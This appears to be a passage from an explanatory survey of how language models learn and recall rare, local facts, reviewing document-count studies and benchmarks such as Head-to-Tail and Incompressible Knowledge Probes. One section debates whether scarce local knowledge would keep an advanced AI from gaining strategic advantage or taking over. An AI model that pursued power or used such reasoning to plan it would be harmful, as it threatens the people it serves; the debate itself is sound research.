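# Long-tail, local and geographically uneven knowledge in language models

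## Rare facts, and why they bear on what AI could do in the world

A large language model is a computer program that learns from an enormous collection of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. In the process it also learns facts, which people can then ask it about. Models do well on presidents, capital cities and famous films, and much worse on village councillors, minor rivers and small towns in poorer countries. Researchers use the term "long tail" for the very many people, places and facts that each appear rarely in text. They use "entity" for the particular person, place, organisation or work that a fact is about.

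Gaps in a model's knowledge of rare facts are a nuisance, and sometimes a danger, for someone asking about a rare disease or a local by-law. They also matter to a dispute about the power of advanced AI. Some writers argue that gaining and keeping power takes knowledge of particular people, places and customs, and that little of this knowledge is written down. They conclude that systems that learn from text are less threatening than their general ability suggests. Their opponents reply that a capable system can find out what it needs when it needs it. The experiments on rare facts are relevant to this dispute, though less directly than they might seem.

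### How a model comes to hold a fact

Training consists of one task, repeated over the whole collection. The model receives the beginning of a text and gives a probability to every possible next token (a token is a word or a piece of one). The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that fix its behaviour, so that the token that actually came next would have had a higher probability. The quantity it tries to make small is the sum, over every token in the collection, of

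−log P(next token | all the tokens before it).

A model can lower its penalty under that formula by storing facts, even though the formula doesn't mention them. For example, a sentence that begins "The capital of Mongolia is" has one overwhelmingly likely continuation. A model that gives the right word a probability of 1 per cent receives a penalty of 4.6, against 0.7 for a model that gives it 50 per cent, so storing the fact helps every time it comes up. *PretrainRL* (2026), a paper on factual errors, describes the objective in these terms and names the unequal frequency of facts in the training text as a primary source of models' false statements. Parametric knowledge is what a model can state from its weights, without looking anything up.

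Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, studied this process by training a small model on short biographies of invented people, each with a unique name and six attributes (birth date, birthplace, university, degree subject, employer and home city). They tested the model on new wordings of the same people's biographies, so that it could not succeed by repeating sentences. The model quickly learned how common each birthplace or employer was in the population. Its performance then stalled at the best level possible from those frequencies alone, before it began to link attributes to individuals. The stall grew almost in proportion to the number of people, since with more people each one appears less often. As soon as the model could recall facts about some individuals, it also began to give overconfident answers about people who were not in its training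 data. Because the people were invented and the model had only 44 million parameters, the timings will not carry over to commercial systems, but the order of learning, general before particular, held when the researchers varied the model's size and design.

*LMEnt* (2025), a set of tools for tracing where each entity appears in the training text, includes a test of a small model every 20,000 training steps. The model kept learning some facts and forgetting others throughout training, and how often an entity appeared in the text did not alone explain which.

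Researchers mostly test a model's knowledge with closed-book questions, which it must answer without documents or search, and compare its replies with known correct answers. Answering is still prediction, and *Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms* (2025) writes it as p(answer | question), the probability of an answer given the question. Two other setups allow documents or search. In retrieval, software fetches documents and gives them to the model before it answers. A browsing agent is a model that searches, opens pages and decides its next step over many rounds.

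### Why most things come up so seldom

Under Zipf's law, the n-th most common word in a language tends to occur about 1/n as often as the most common one. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey of research on rare facts, describes the facts in web text as following roughly the same pattern.

Suppose a collection contains a billion mentions of a million entities, and each entity's share of mentions is proportional to 1/rank. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000,000 is about 14.4, so the top entity receives 1/14.4 of the mentions, or about 69 million. The thousandth receives about 69,000 and the last about 69. The lower half of the list receives about 48 million mentions in total, which is about 5 per cent of all mentions and fewer than the top entity receives alone.

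Sixty-nine mentions of an entity may not include a particular fact about it. A small town, for example, can come up 69 times in railway timetables and football fixtures without a single sentence on who runs it. Adding more text of the same kind doesn't change the proportions. If the collection doubles, the last entity has about 139 mentions and the first has about 139 million.

Badhe and colleagues point out that the expected adjustment a fact makes to a model's weights during training is proportional to its share of the text. A common fact repeatedly adjusts the weights in the same direction, while a rare one does so only occasionally, and later training on more common material may undo its effect. The model can also reduce its training loss without learning the fact by guessing whatever is typical. In their example, a model assumes that a person born in eighteenth-century France was a peasant.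 Researchers have since measured how closely accuracy follows the number of relevant training documents.

The survey finds no agreed definition of long-tail knowledge and sorts it by the cause of its scarcity. Few people may write online in the language or dialect, or those who write online may pay little attention to the region. The subject may be specialised. The events may have happened after the developer collected the text, or so long ago that little about them reached the web. These causes overlap, as they would for the history of a district whose people write in Amharic. Rarity also depends partly on where one looks, since a fact that hardly appears on the web as a whole can be basic knowledge to a contract lawyer.

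### Four ways of not knowing

A wrong answer to a closed-book question does not reveal what went wrong, and "the model does not know" can describe four different situations.

Some facts may never have been written down. The Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning*, an essay against the idea that AI could run an economy, gives the example of a farmer who knows that one corner of a field drains badly. The farmer could easily write this down, but other knowledge is harder to put into words. The essay also describes a bank manager who senses from a borrower's posture and rhythm of speech that something is wrong, but could not list the cues. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called such knowledge tacit.

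A fact may also be written down but missing from the training text. This is mostly the case for private company databases, personnel files and undigitised archives, and for everything that happened after the developer collected the text.

A fact can also be in the training text and leave no usable trace in the weights. Besides the weak training signal from rare facts, Badhe and colleagues list two structural causes. The software that divides text into tokens breaks rare names into many fragments, which makes them harder to learn. Models also represent more features than they have separate room for, so representations overlap, and the interference degrades rare ones most.

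Finally, the model may have stored the fact and still fail to produce it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) test whether a fact is missing from a model or stored but unreachable. They call a fact encoded if the weights hold it, which they infer from the model's ability to complete the fact in a context like its training text. They show the model a Wikipedia passage up to the point where the answer comes, or ask the question straight after the passage. If more than half of the gradable responses to either task are right, the fact counts as encoded. Recall means producing a stored fact in answer to an ordinary question. A model might say correctly that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, yet fail when someone asks which famous band first played there. To count as knowing the fact, it must pass four questions, two in each direction. This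 standard is deliberately stricter than the one for encoding, so part of any gap between the facts a model encodes and the facts it knows comes from that choice.

Badhe and colleagues describe two more reasons a model can fail to state a fact it has stored. Training for caution may teach it to decline obscure questions, and common methods of picking each word discard improbable candidates, some of which are right. Their survey gathers such mechanisms from other researchers' papers and does not estimate how much each contributes.

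Models fail on rare facts for different reasons, which need different remedies. A larger model or more repetition in training may help with facts the model saw but did not learn, and a better prompt or longer reasoning may help with facts it learned but fails to recall. None of these helps with a company's private records, which the model needs access to, or with which corner of a field is wet, which someone has to observe in person. The usual benchmarks cover only some of these cases. Their questions need an answer key, which researchers commonly take from Wikipedia or a database, so they test only obscure facts that somebody has published.

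### The sceptical argument

Local knowledge is knowledge of the particular people, sites, rules and customs of one place. The sceptical argument runs from there to a conclusion about strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to let its holder prevail over rivals on matters that count:

1. Gaining and holding power depends on knowing particular people, sites and arrangements.
2. People seldom or never write about these.
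3. Models know poorly what people seldom write about.
4. Models cannot easily make up the lack when they need to.

If all four steps hold, models that learn from text are less dangerous than their general ability suggests. The numbered argument is a reconstruction from the work of several writers, most of whom were addressing a somewhat different question.

The oldest part comes from economics. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) argues that a central planner could not do the work of a market. Hayek accepted that a body of experts might command the best scientific knowledge, but pointed out that there is also knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which steamers will sail half empty, which machine stands idle and who has surplus stock. This knowledge goes out of date quickly, and it cannot reach the centre as statistics, because statistics lump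 together things that differ in location, quality and other ways that may decide the matter. The argument supports steps 1 and 2 well for an economy, but less securely for power. Hayek's planner has to allocate everything, whereas someone seeking power needs only what serves their own ends, and may need only the means of getting power.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee applied the point to AI in late 2023, in Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*. He was responding to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) warned that an advanced system could take over the world. Lee thinks chess has misled people. Chess players can see the whole board and the rules are fixed, so more computing power always helps. Running an organisation or fighting a war, he argues, depends at least as much on knowledge, and knowledge of one thing does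 not substitute for knowledge of another. Rocket companies know about rockets, and armies know about weapons and will not teach a rogue AI. Much of the knowledge that matters is in the heads and private databases of millions of people and organisations. The rest has to be learned by trial and error, which is slow and requires human help.

This is the fullest statement of the argument by a named writer, and it depends very little on step 3. Lee observed that models need thousands of documents to begin to understand a topic, but he expected later models to need fewer. His argument depends instead on access, and it concerns the know-how of large organisations more than facts about obscure people and places, so a test on small towns would bear on it only slightly. He also forecast that AI would level off around the frontier of human knowledge on many tasks. That forecast has held up poorly in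 mathematics, where models now solve long-standing problems on their own.

*The Future Worth Building Is Human*, published in mid-2026 by the AI company Thinking Machines, argues that intelligence alone is not enough outside fields like mathematics and chess, which have a clear goal and no hidden knowledge. Productive knowledge, it says, is tacit, local and fleeting, so collecting it for a central intelligence meets the same problem that central planning did. The company's business is models that customers adapt with their own knowledge, so it has a stake in this conclusion.

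Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the most careful support for step 4 in their 2025 essay on AI as "normal technology" for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that much knowledge in organisations is tacit, so developers will have to learn by experience, sector by sector and sometimes firm by firm, while privacy concerns limit what anyone shares. Self-driving cars took over two decades of gradually harder road conditions, whereas the game-playing program AlphaZero needed a few hours of play against itself. This gives reason to expect slow progress, but doesn't settle whether the knowledge will stay out of reach. Luke Drago argues that because training data represent tacit and local knowledge poorly, people can more easily resist whoever tries to centralise power with AI.

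The political scientist Francis Fukuyama makes a separate argument that is easily confused with this one. In *Superintelligence Isn't Enough* (2025), he asks why poor cities lack clean water when everyone knows what a good water system looks like. His answer is that residents do not want to pay for it, unionised workers fear for their jobs, and armed gangs profit from reselling water. He grants that a superintelligent machine might understand all this, but says it might still have no way to overcome it. The obstacle he describes is other people's interests, which no finding about rare facts would remove.

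Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig disagree in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025). They argue that powerful AI can codify local knowledge that used to be tacit, which erodes the advantage of leaving decisions to the people on the spot. Driving is a difficult example for the sceptics. Polanyi held that no schooling in theory could replace a driver's skill, and the Cosmos Institute concedes that cars now drive themselves well. It responds that driving is a narrow physical problem, while judging a borrower means interpreting another person.

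### What would count as evidence

Step 1 is a historical question that no benchmark can settle. Answering it requires historical evidence and argument about whether the people who gained power already knew the area or acquired maps, informants and allies along the way.

Step 2 combines two claims, that people seldom write about local matters and that they never do. How much a search engine can help depends on which is true. One could test this by taking local information that people need and checking whether anyone has published it.

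Most of the experiments address step 3. Researchers ask models closed-book questions and sort the results by some measure of rarity, such as document counts, page views, country or county. Repeating the questions on larger models can show whether the gap between common and rare facts closes, and tests of encoding can show whether an answer the model failed to give was in its weights.

Testing step 4 requires models with tools. Tests could ask the same questions with search turned on, have browsing agents look up local information or obscure people, or require an agent to learn the facts of a site while doing a job there. If a model failed from memory but succeeded with a search engine, step 3 would still be true but would matter much less. Failure with search is harder to interpret, because the page may not exist, it may be behind a login, or the agent may have looked in the wrong place.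 A better agent would fix only the last of these problems.

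## How accuracy rises with the number of training documents

To test whether models know less about facts that people seldom write about, researchers need to know how often each fact appears in the training text and how often models get it right. The first is hard to measure because training collections run to hundreds of gigabytes and many developers keep theirs private. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) was among the first studies to measure both for large models. The final version appeared in 2023 and the models it tested are now outdated, but researchers still use its method, and its main result has held up in newer models.

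### Counting relevant documents

Searching a collection for an entity's name gives a poor count of the documents about that entity. "Buffalo" can mean a city, an animal or a football team, and a page about the team may call it "the Bills". *LMEnt* reports that when a search covered every known alias of an entity, as few as 27 per cent of the retrieved passages were about it.

Kandpal and colleagues instead used an entity linker, a program that finds names in a text and identifies from the context which Wikipedia entry each one refers to. They ran the linker, DBpedia Spotlight, on 2.1 terabytes of text from the Pile, C4, OpenWebText, the English part of ROOTS, and Wikipedia. This took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores. For each entity, they stored a list of the documents that mention it.

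They then ran the linker on two public sets of questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, which consists of real Google searches. For example, they took the entities Dante Alighieri and Florence from the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?" and its answer. They counted a document as relevant if it mentioned both. If a question named several entities, they kept the one that appeared most often alongside the answer. They dropped questions with no relevant documents, reasoning that a count of zero probably meant a linking error.

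This is a rough count, since a document can mention Dante and Florence without saying that he was born there. The researchers relied on an earlier finding that texts naming both the subject and object of a fact often state the fact. To check this, they read one randomly chosen relevant document for each of 300 TriviaQA questions. Of these documents, 33 per cent contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27 per cent contained relevant but insufficient information.

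The number of documents that mention both the question entity and the answer entity predicts accuracy better than the number that mention either one. Accuracy also rises with the number of documents that mention the question entity, whether or not they also mention the answer, but only because famous entities tend to appear with the answer in more documents. Among questions whose two entities appeared together in fewer than five documents, the single-entity counts had no relation to accuracy. *LMEnt*, whose annotations also cover pronouns and descriptions such as "the team", likewise found that joint mentions of subject and answer tracked accuracy more closely than Wikipedia page views or mentions of either one alone.

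### The curve

The main tests used GPT-Neo models, with 125 million to 20 billion parameters, and BLOOM models, with 560 million to 176 billion. The training text for both families is public. Each prompt contained four solved examples followed by the question, and an answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched an accepted answer.

On TriviaQA, the largest BLOOM model answered 25 per cent of questions correctly when there were about 10 relevant training documents and more than 55 per cent when there were about 10,000. Accuracy rose by roughly 10 percentage points for each tenfold increase in documents, so the first 10 points took about 90 more documents and the last 10 took about 9,000 more. Larger models did better throughout, and on questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, the largest BLOOM model was over four times as accurate as the smallest. Results on Natural Questions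 followed the same pattern.

Many TriviaQA questions are about things with between 100 and 100,000 relevant documents, and even the obscure ones cover subjects that someone thought worth including in a quiz. A parish councillor who appears on one web page has far fewer relevant documents than the lowest counts on this curve.

Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026), in *NanoKnow*, repeated the measurement with a stricter count. They used small models trained only on a public collection of 97 million educational web documents. For each question, they searched for documents containing the answer, then had a language model read the surrounding passage and reject documents where the answer appeared only by coincidence. Accuracy was more than twice as high on questions with more than 50 confirmed documents as on those with one to five. The smallest models, with 561 million parameters, showed no such rise and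 could answer almost nothing from memory.

Gu and colleagues also kept the questions for which they found no supporting document, whereas Kandpal's team had dropped such questions. On Natural Questions, a model with 1.9 billion parameters answered 0.8 per cent of these correctly, compared with about 20 per cent of the supported ones. This is the clearest evidence in either study that small models can rarely answer a question correctly when the fact was not in their training data.

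Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, counted entities with the same linker. They found that accuracy rose with frequency in all ten models, of up to 32 billion parameters, that they could check against public training text. However, one model correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ but answered "actor" when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back. The entity's count is the same for both names, so it cannot explain the difference.

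### Whether rare questions are just harder

Questions with few relevant training documents might be inherently harder, for example because they are worded more confusingly or have several defensible answers. Accuracy would then be lower on these questions even if the number of documents had no effect on what the model learned.

Kandpal and colleagues tested this explanation with human answers to Natural Questions. Five people had answered each question with the necessary background text in front of them, and the researchers scored one person's answer against the other four. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the reverse of the models' pattern. If the rare questions had been confusing or badly posed, people should have done worst on them. The researchers suggest this is because questions about obscure subjects tend to ask for simple facts, and the Wikipedia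 pages on those subjects are shorter and so easier to search.

The comparison shows that the rare questions have clear answers that a reader can find, so a lack of training documents is the more likely reason for the models' failures. It does not show that people know rare facts better than models do, because the annotators could read the answers in the text and would presumably have missed most of them without it.

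### Removing the documents and training again

Kandpal and colleagues also tested directly whether relevant documents cause higher accuracy. They trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4. They then took 100 TriviaQA questions from each band of document counts, deleted every document relevant to those questions from C4, and trained a second model from scratch on the rest. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents. The difference was small on questions that originally had few, because the first model had already done badly on them.

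The deletions removed about 30 per cent of C4, so the second model also had 30 per cent less training and was slightly worse overall. The researchers compared the two models only on the questions whose documents they had deleted, so the comparison does not separate the effect of losing those documents from the effect of less training. Training a third model after deleting a random 30 per cent of C4 would have separated the two effects.

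A newer experiment avoids most of this problem. *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) used two OLMo 2 models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, whose developers published the training text and copies of the models saved at many points during training. The team found facts that a model first got right at a certain point in its training. In the stretch of training just before that point, they replaced the documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer, then ran the stretch again. This changed between 0.5 and 4.7 per cent of the documents. Accuracy fell on the targeted facts and barely moved on the others. When the team instead moved such documents to an earlier stretch, the model learned more of the facts early.

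Joint mentions therefore cause some of the learning, but not all of it. After the replacement, accuracy on the targeted facts was still 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above what a model would score by always giving the most common answer. Learning stopped only when the team replaced every document that mentioned either entity, which was 17 to 44 per cent of the text. Nadkarni and colleagues suggest that the rest of the learning may have come from earlier training, or from chains of documents that link the two entities through a third. If the second explanation is right, a model could sometimes learn a local fact that no single document states, though the experiment does not show how often.

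### More text, or larger models

Kandpal and colleagues expected that collecting more text would do little to close the gap, because enlarging a collection by a moderate factor such as five usually improves accuracy only slightly. The BLOOM curve rises 10 points for each tenfold increase in relevant documents, so as a rough estimate, five times as many would add about 7 points.

They also doubted that different sources would help. When they ranked the TriviaQA questions by number of relevant documents in each collection, the rank correlations between collections ran from 0.87 to 0.97, where 1 would mean an identical order. ROOTS and the Pile, which different groups had compiled independently, had a correlation of 0.96. A question with few relevant documents in one collection generally has few in the others, so more web text would mostly add documents about things that the existing text already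 covers well.

This finding applies to quiz questions and to general collections of mainly English text. It does not rule out gains from text chosen for its subject, such as council minutes, regional newspapers or company manuals. This limit is important for the sceptical argument because a developer who wanted a model to know one district would collect documents about that district rather than more general web text.

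The other option is a larger model. On questions from the Natural Questions dataset with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose almost in a straight line with the logarithm of model size. The line accounted for 98 per cent of the variation in accuracy between models (R² = 0.98). Kandpal and colleagues extended it and concluded that a BLOOM model would need more than 10^18 parameters to match either a strong supervised system or human performance. In their introduction they give a different figure, 10^15, for "competitive" accuracy on long-tail questions.

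The two figures differ by a factor of a thousand, and estimates of this kind are very sensitive to small changes. If accuracy rises by s points with each tenfold increase in size, and a model of size N falls d points short of the target, the size it needs is

N × 10^(d/s).

To close a shortfall of 40 points, the model must be about 4.6 million times larger if each tenfold increase in size adds 6 points, but 100,000 times larger if each adds 8. The R² doesn't make the estimate less sensitive to the slope, because it measures only how well the line fits existing models. BLOOM's sizes span two and a half powers of ten, and the higher estimate extends the line by almost seven more. Kandpal and colleagues report in an appendix that how much larger the model must be depends on the model family and the set of questions.

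The target was also demanding, because the supervised system retrieved documents before it answered and the human annotators had the text in front of them. The estimate is therefore the size at which a model working from memory would match people and software that can look things up. It has not held up as a general forecast. *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) estimates about 50 trillion parameters for a different task, recalling scholarly references on a very rare topic.

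### Giving the model the page

Kandpal and colleagues thought the most promising remedy was to let models look things up. They first gave the GPT-Neo models a 300-word Wikipedia passage containing the answer to each question. Accuracy rose sharply, especially on the rare questions. With the passage, accuracy fell as the number of relevant documents increased, as it had for people. The models could already interpret the rare questions and had lacked only the facts needed to answer them.

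In practice a system has to find the right passage first. The researchers used BM25, a standard keyword method that ranks passages by how many of the question's words they contain, with more weight on uncommon words. They put the three highest-ranked Wikipedia paragraphs before each question. The models then scored higher than they had closed-book at every level of document count, and again gained most on rare questions. BM25 was slightly less likely to find the answer when a question had few relevant documents, so rare questions remained at some disadvantage.

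Gu and colleagues obtained a less favourable result. They gave their models about 200 words from a training document that contained the answer, and the models still did better on facts with many training documents, although accuracy rose less steeply than in the closed-book test. The result may have been less favourable because an ordinary web page gives the answer less directly than a Wikipedia paragraph on the subject. Irrelevant passages also lowered accuracy. On Natural Questions, one 1.9-billion-parameter model scored 49 per cent with the right passage alone, 45 per cent with one irrelevant passage added, and 38 per cent with four.

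These tests are early evidence against step 4 of the sceptical argument, that models cannot easily make up for what they lack. Weak models using a keyword search method from the 1990s recovered much of what they had failed to learn. But the Natural Questions tests favoured search, because it covered Wikipedia, where the answers came from.

### Head-to-Tail: popularity in place of document counts

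Counting documents requires access to the training text, which rules out most commercial models. *Head-to-Tail* (Sun, Xu and colleagues at Meta, 2023) measured popularity instead, so it could include GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. It tested 16 models on 18,171 questions generated from databases of films, books, academic work and general knowledge.

The researchers sorted entities of each type by a measure of popularity, such as a film's number of votes on the website IMDb, and divided the list into three groups with equal total popularity. In their worked example, twelve entities have scores of 8, 4, 2, 2 and eight 1s. The first entity is the head, the next three are the torso and the last eight are the tail, so each group totals 8. Real lists are much more lopsided. On IMDb, the head had 767 titles and the torso 4,113, while the tail had more than 7.5 million, over 99.9 per cent of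 the total.

The instructions told the models to answer "unsure" if they did not know, so the researchers could separate wrong answers from admissions of ignorance.

| Percentage of questions | Head | Torso | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, correct | 40.3 | 33.4 | 19.0 |
| GPT-4, wrong | 23.3 | 19.7 | 15.9 |
| GPT-4, correct on films only | 59.3 | 55.0 | 10.9 |
| Llama 2 (70 billion parameters), correct | 16.2 | 13.2 | 6.1 |
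| Llama 2 (70 billion parameters), wrong | 30.3 | 33.0 | 38.6 |

GPT-4 answered 30.9 per cent of all questions correctly, but an average like this depends heavily on how the researchers choose the questions. GPT-4's average on films was 41.7 per cent because each group supplied a third of the questions. But almost everything on IMDb is in the tail, so the expected score for a film or person picked at random is close to 11 per cent.

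The two models also failed differently. As the subjects became more obscure, GPT-4 gave fewer wrong answers while Llama 2 gave more. GPT-4 gave no answer to about 65 per cent of the tail questions. Someone who relies on a model for local information can look elsewhere if it answers "unsure", but may not notice a wrong answer that sounds confident.

Few people would ask some of the questions, such as the profession of a visual-effects worker known for a single film. When Sun and colleagues kept only the more natural types of question, GPT-4's accuracy on books rose from 21.3 to 39.1 per cent, but accuracy still declined from head to tail. The benchmark measures what a model states when it is allowed to decline, and this depends on the prompt. Adding an example question of the same type raised ChatGPT's accuracy on tail entities from 9.5 to 15.4 per cent, but almost doubled its rate of wrong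 answers, from 10.5 to 20.2 per cent.

Popularity only approximates the number of training documents. A film can collect many votes even if little has been written about its sound editor. Still, accuracy fell with popularity across databases and models, with a few exceptions such as books, where GPT-4 did slightly better on moderately popular entries than on the most popular ones.

Sun and colleagues disagree with Kandpal's team about model size. The 33-billion- and 65-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA, trained on the same text, scored 18.2 and 17.8 per cent overall. Sun and colleagues took this as a sign that, once a model is large enough, the amount of training text matters more than further size. One pair of models is weak evidence for that conclusion, and BLOOM's accuracy on rare questions kept rising up to 176 billion parameters.

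## Model size and obscure facts, measured on models up to 2026

Researchers can now test the disagreement between Sun's team and Kandpal's over model size, because developers have released many more models whose size is public. Li's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compared 93 of them, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, and found that knowledge of obscure facts kept growing with size.

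Bojie Li, chief scientist at the AI assistant start-up Pine AI, spent three years asking each new model about Hackergame, an annual computer-security contest at his university in China. In May 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o knew that the contest existed but invented the names of its challenges. Nine months later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed 19 real challenges from 2023, and by April 2026 several models could list challenges from consecutive years. Li turned this informal check into a benchmark, mainly to estimate the size of models whose developers don't disclose it.

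### Why a founding year has to be stored

The method depends on facts that a model cannot work out by reasoning. A model can multiply two numbers it has never seen together, but it cannot infer that Hackergame began in 2014 from its name or purpose.

General knowledge can narrow down the year an institution was founded. If the year is probably between 1500 and 2025, there are about 500 possibilities. A bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options, so picking one year out of 500 takes log₂ 500, or about 9 bits. A model that could infer the decade from other clues would still need about 3.3 bits to pick the year. Better reasoning can therefore reduce how much a model must store for some facts, but the model must hold the rest of the information in its weights. If each parameter can hold only a limited number of bits, the number of such facts a model knows sets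 a minimum for its size.

### Seven tiers of obscurity

The benchmark has 1,400 questions, 200 in each of seven tiers. GPT-5 wrote 401 of them, mostly easy ones. About 82 per cent of its candidate questions fell into the two easiest tiers even when Li asked for harder ones, since a model cannot write a question about a fact it has not learned. For the harder tiers, he took 557 questions from Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia, and used publication records to write 345 about individual computer scientists. The remaining 97 filled gaps in the easier tiers.

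Six reference models of increasing size determined the tiers. Each question belongs to the tier of the smallest reference model that answered it correctly, and tier 7 holds the questions that all six got wrong. Li discarded about 15 per cent of the candidate questions because a larger reference model failed where a smaller one had succeeded, which often meant that the question was ambiguous. The last column of the table shows how much accuracy rose with size among the 93 models.

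| Tier | First reference model to answer correctly | Parameters | Percentage points gained per tenfold increase in size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.5 billion | 7.2 |
| 2 | Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.6 billion | 14.4 |
| 3 | Qwen 3 32B | 32 billion | 27.5 |
| 4 | Qwen 3 235B | 235 billion | 29.7 |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 22.4 |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | undisclosed | 7.7 |
| 7 | none | – | 2.2 |

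Model size makes little difference in tiers 1 and 7, because even small models answer most tier 1 questions and few of the 93 models answer many tier 7 questions.

### Size, time and the fitted line

A model's overall score is the average of its seven tier scores. Li fitted a straight line to the score A and the number of parameters N:

A = α log₁₀ N + β.

The slope α was 15.9 percentage points per tenfold increase in parameters, and the line explained 91 per cent of the variation between models (R² = 0.910). All 93 models are open-weight, meaning their developers publish the weights, which reveal the size. Li excluded models that refused abnormally often or had lost knowledge in later training, which makes the fit look somewhat better than it would with every available model included.

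Many of the largest models are mixtures of experts, which divide their weights into groups and use only some of the groups for each token. Among these models, the total number of parameters predicted the score better than the number used per token (R² of 0.67 against 0.41). A model seems to store facts across all its weights, including those it doesn't use for most tokens.

On reasoning tests, small models have quickly caught up with older, larger ones. According to one estimate, known as the Densing Law, a new model can match one twice its size released three and a half months earlier. Li checked for a similar trend in factual knowledge by adding release dates to the fit, using 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026. At a fixed size, the score rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.04 to +0.33. The Densing Law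 would have implied a rise of 1.29 points a month. On GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific reasoning, models of a given size gained about 2 points a month.

The rise is statistically indistinguishable from zero, though the top of the interval is 4 points a year, about what a model would gain from being 1.8 times larger. The data are consistent with slow improvement but rule out anything like the pace seen in reasoning. Sturgeon and Chan (2026) repeated the test in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, adjusting for developer and model family, and reached the same conclusion.

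### The hardest questions

On tier 6, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered 67.4 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 43.9 per cent for GPT-5. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest open-weight model in the comparison, scored 16.5 per cent when it answered directly and 46.4 per cent when it reasoned first. That gain was unusually large. Across 30 models that Li tested both ways, reasoning raised the overall score by an average of 2.3 points and added nothing on tier 7.

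The best models answered about 22 to 28 per cent of tier 7 questions correctly, and the median model about 8 per cent. Lucky guesses and nine questions that Li judged too easy for the tier raised these scores, but errors in the answer key lowered them. For example, Wikidata gave 2015 as the founding year of Makran Medical College in Pakistan, while Wikipedia gave 2017. A model that knows the true answer to such a question is marked wrong, so the question looks more obscure than it is. When Li corrected several wrong answers, the questions moved from tier 7 to tier 5.

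The questions about computer scientists asked for each person's research field and one paper, system, institution or co-author connected with their work. A model received full marks only if it gave both, so guessing a likely field was not enough. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably give both for researchers with 10 to 50 citations. On average, 7 per cent of models recognised a researcher with fewer than 100 citations, 38 per cent one with 1,000 to 4,999, and 59 per cent one with more than 10,000.

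Citations and a related measure, the h-index, explained only about 35 per cent of the variation in how widely models recognised these researchers. Every model recognised Tri Dao, who had about 3,000 citations in Li's data, probably because programmers often mention his FlashAttention software. Only 18 per cent of models recognised the database researcher Dan Suciu, who had 24,000. Li concluded that tutorials, documentation and blog posts that repeat a person's name matter more than academic standing. His closer study of the causes covered only 20 people, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

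After adjustment for citations, models also recognised researchers with common East Asian names half as often as those with distinctive names (22.6 against 44.6 per cent). Some of this gap comes from ambiguous questions. Sturgeon and Chan found that about a quarter of the researcher questions in the first version used a name shared by at least two researchers with 50 or more citations each.

Models knew the founding years of academic journals about 20 percentage points more often than the journals' Wikipedia coverage would predict. They knew the founding years of towns and other places about 31 points less often than predicted. References to a journal article usually include dates, while most pages that mention a town are about its weather, sport or transport.

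### Refusals, guesses and the reference models

Li's revised scoring gives no credit for "I don't know" and no penalty for a wrong answer, so a model that declines to answer when unsure scores lower than one with the same knowledge that guesses. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.1 per cent overall, and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6 per cent. On tier 5, Sonnet 4 declined 85 per cent of the questions and 3.7 Sonnet declined 15 per cent. Most of the difference in scores is probably due to Sonnet 4 declining more often, but these results don't show how many of the declined questions it could have answered.

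Guessing has the opposite effect. Models answered 37 to 47 per cent of questions about years wrongly, compared with under 1 per cent of those about capitals, because any plausible year can serve as a guess. A model that can narrow the date to one decade will guess the right year one time in ten.

The way Li built the tiers also favours some models. Tier 6 consists of questions that Gemini 3.1 Pro answered correctly and tier 7 of questions it did not, so Gemini's score of about 90 per cent on tier 6 was guaranteed. The related Gemini Flash models benefit too, and Li left the whole family out of his size estimates. GPT-5.5 had no such advantage, but its scores still depend on the choice of Gemini as the reference model, because a different one would have produced somewhat different tiers.

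These choices matter most for the size estimates. The first version of the paper, from April 2026, put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturgeon and Chan found that Li's code had raised negative tier scores to zero, contrary to the paper's description. This raised the scores of small models that often guessed wrong, which flattened the line, so a high score implied a larger model. They also flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions as ambiguous or wrong. After correcting both problems, they estimated GPT-5.5 at 1.5 trillion parameters, but they did not trust that figure either. Li replied that AI agents had produced the paper, code and data in about four days, and that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. The revised version gives 4.7 trillion, with a range from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

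The estimates for models of undisclosed size are therefore rough at best. The evidence that knowledge increases with size is much stronger, because it comes from models whose size is public and the increase remained after Sturgeon and Chan's corrections.

### How many facts fit in a model

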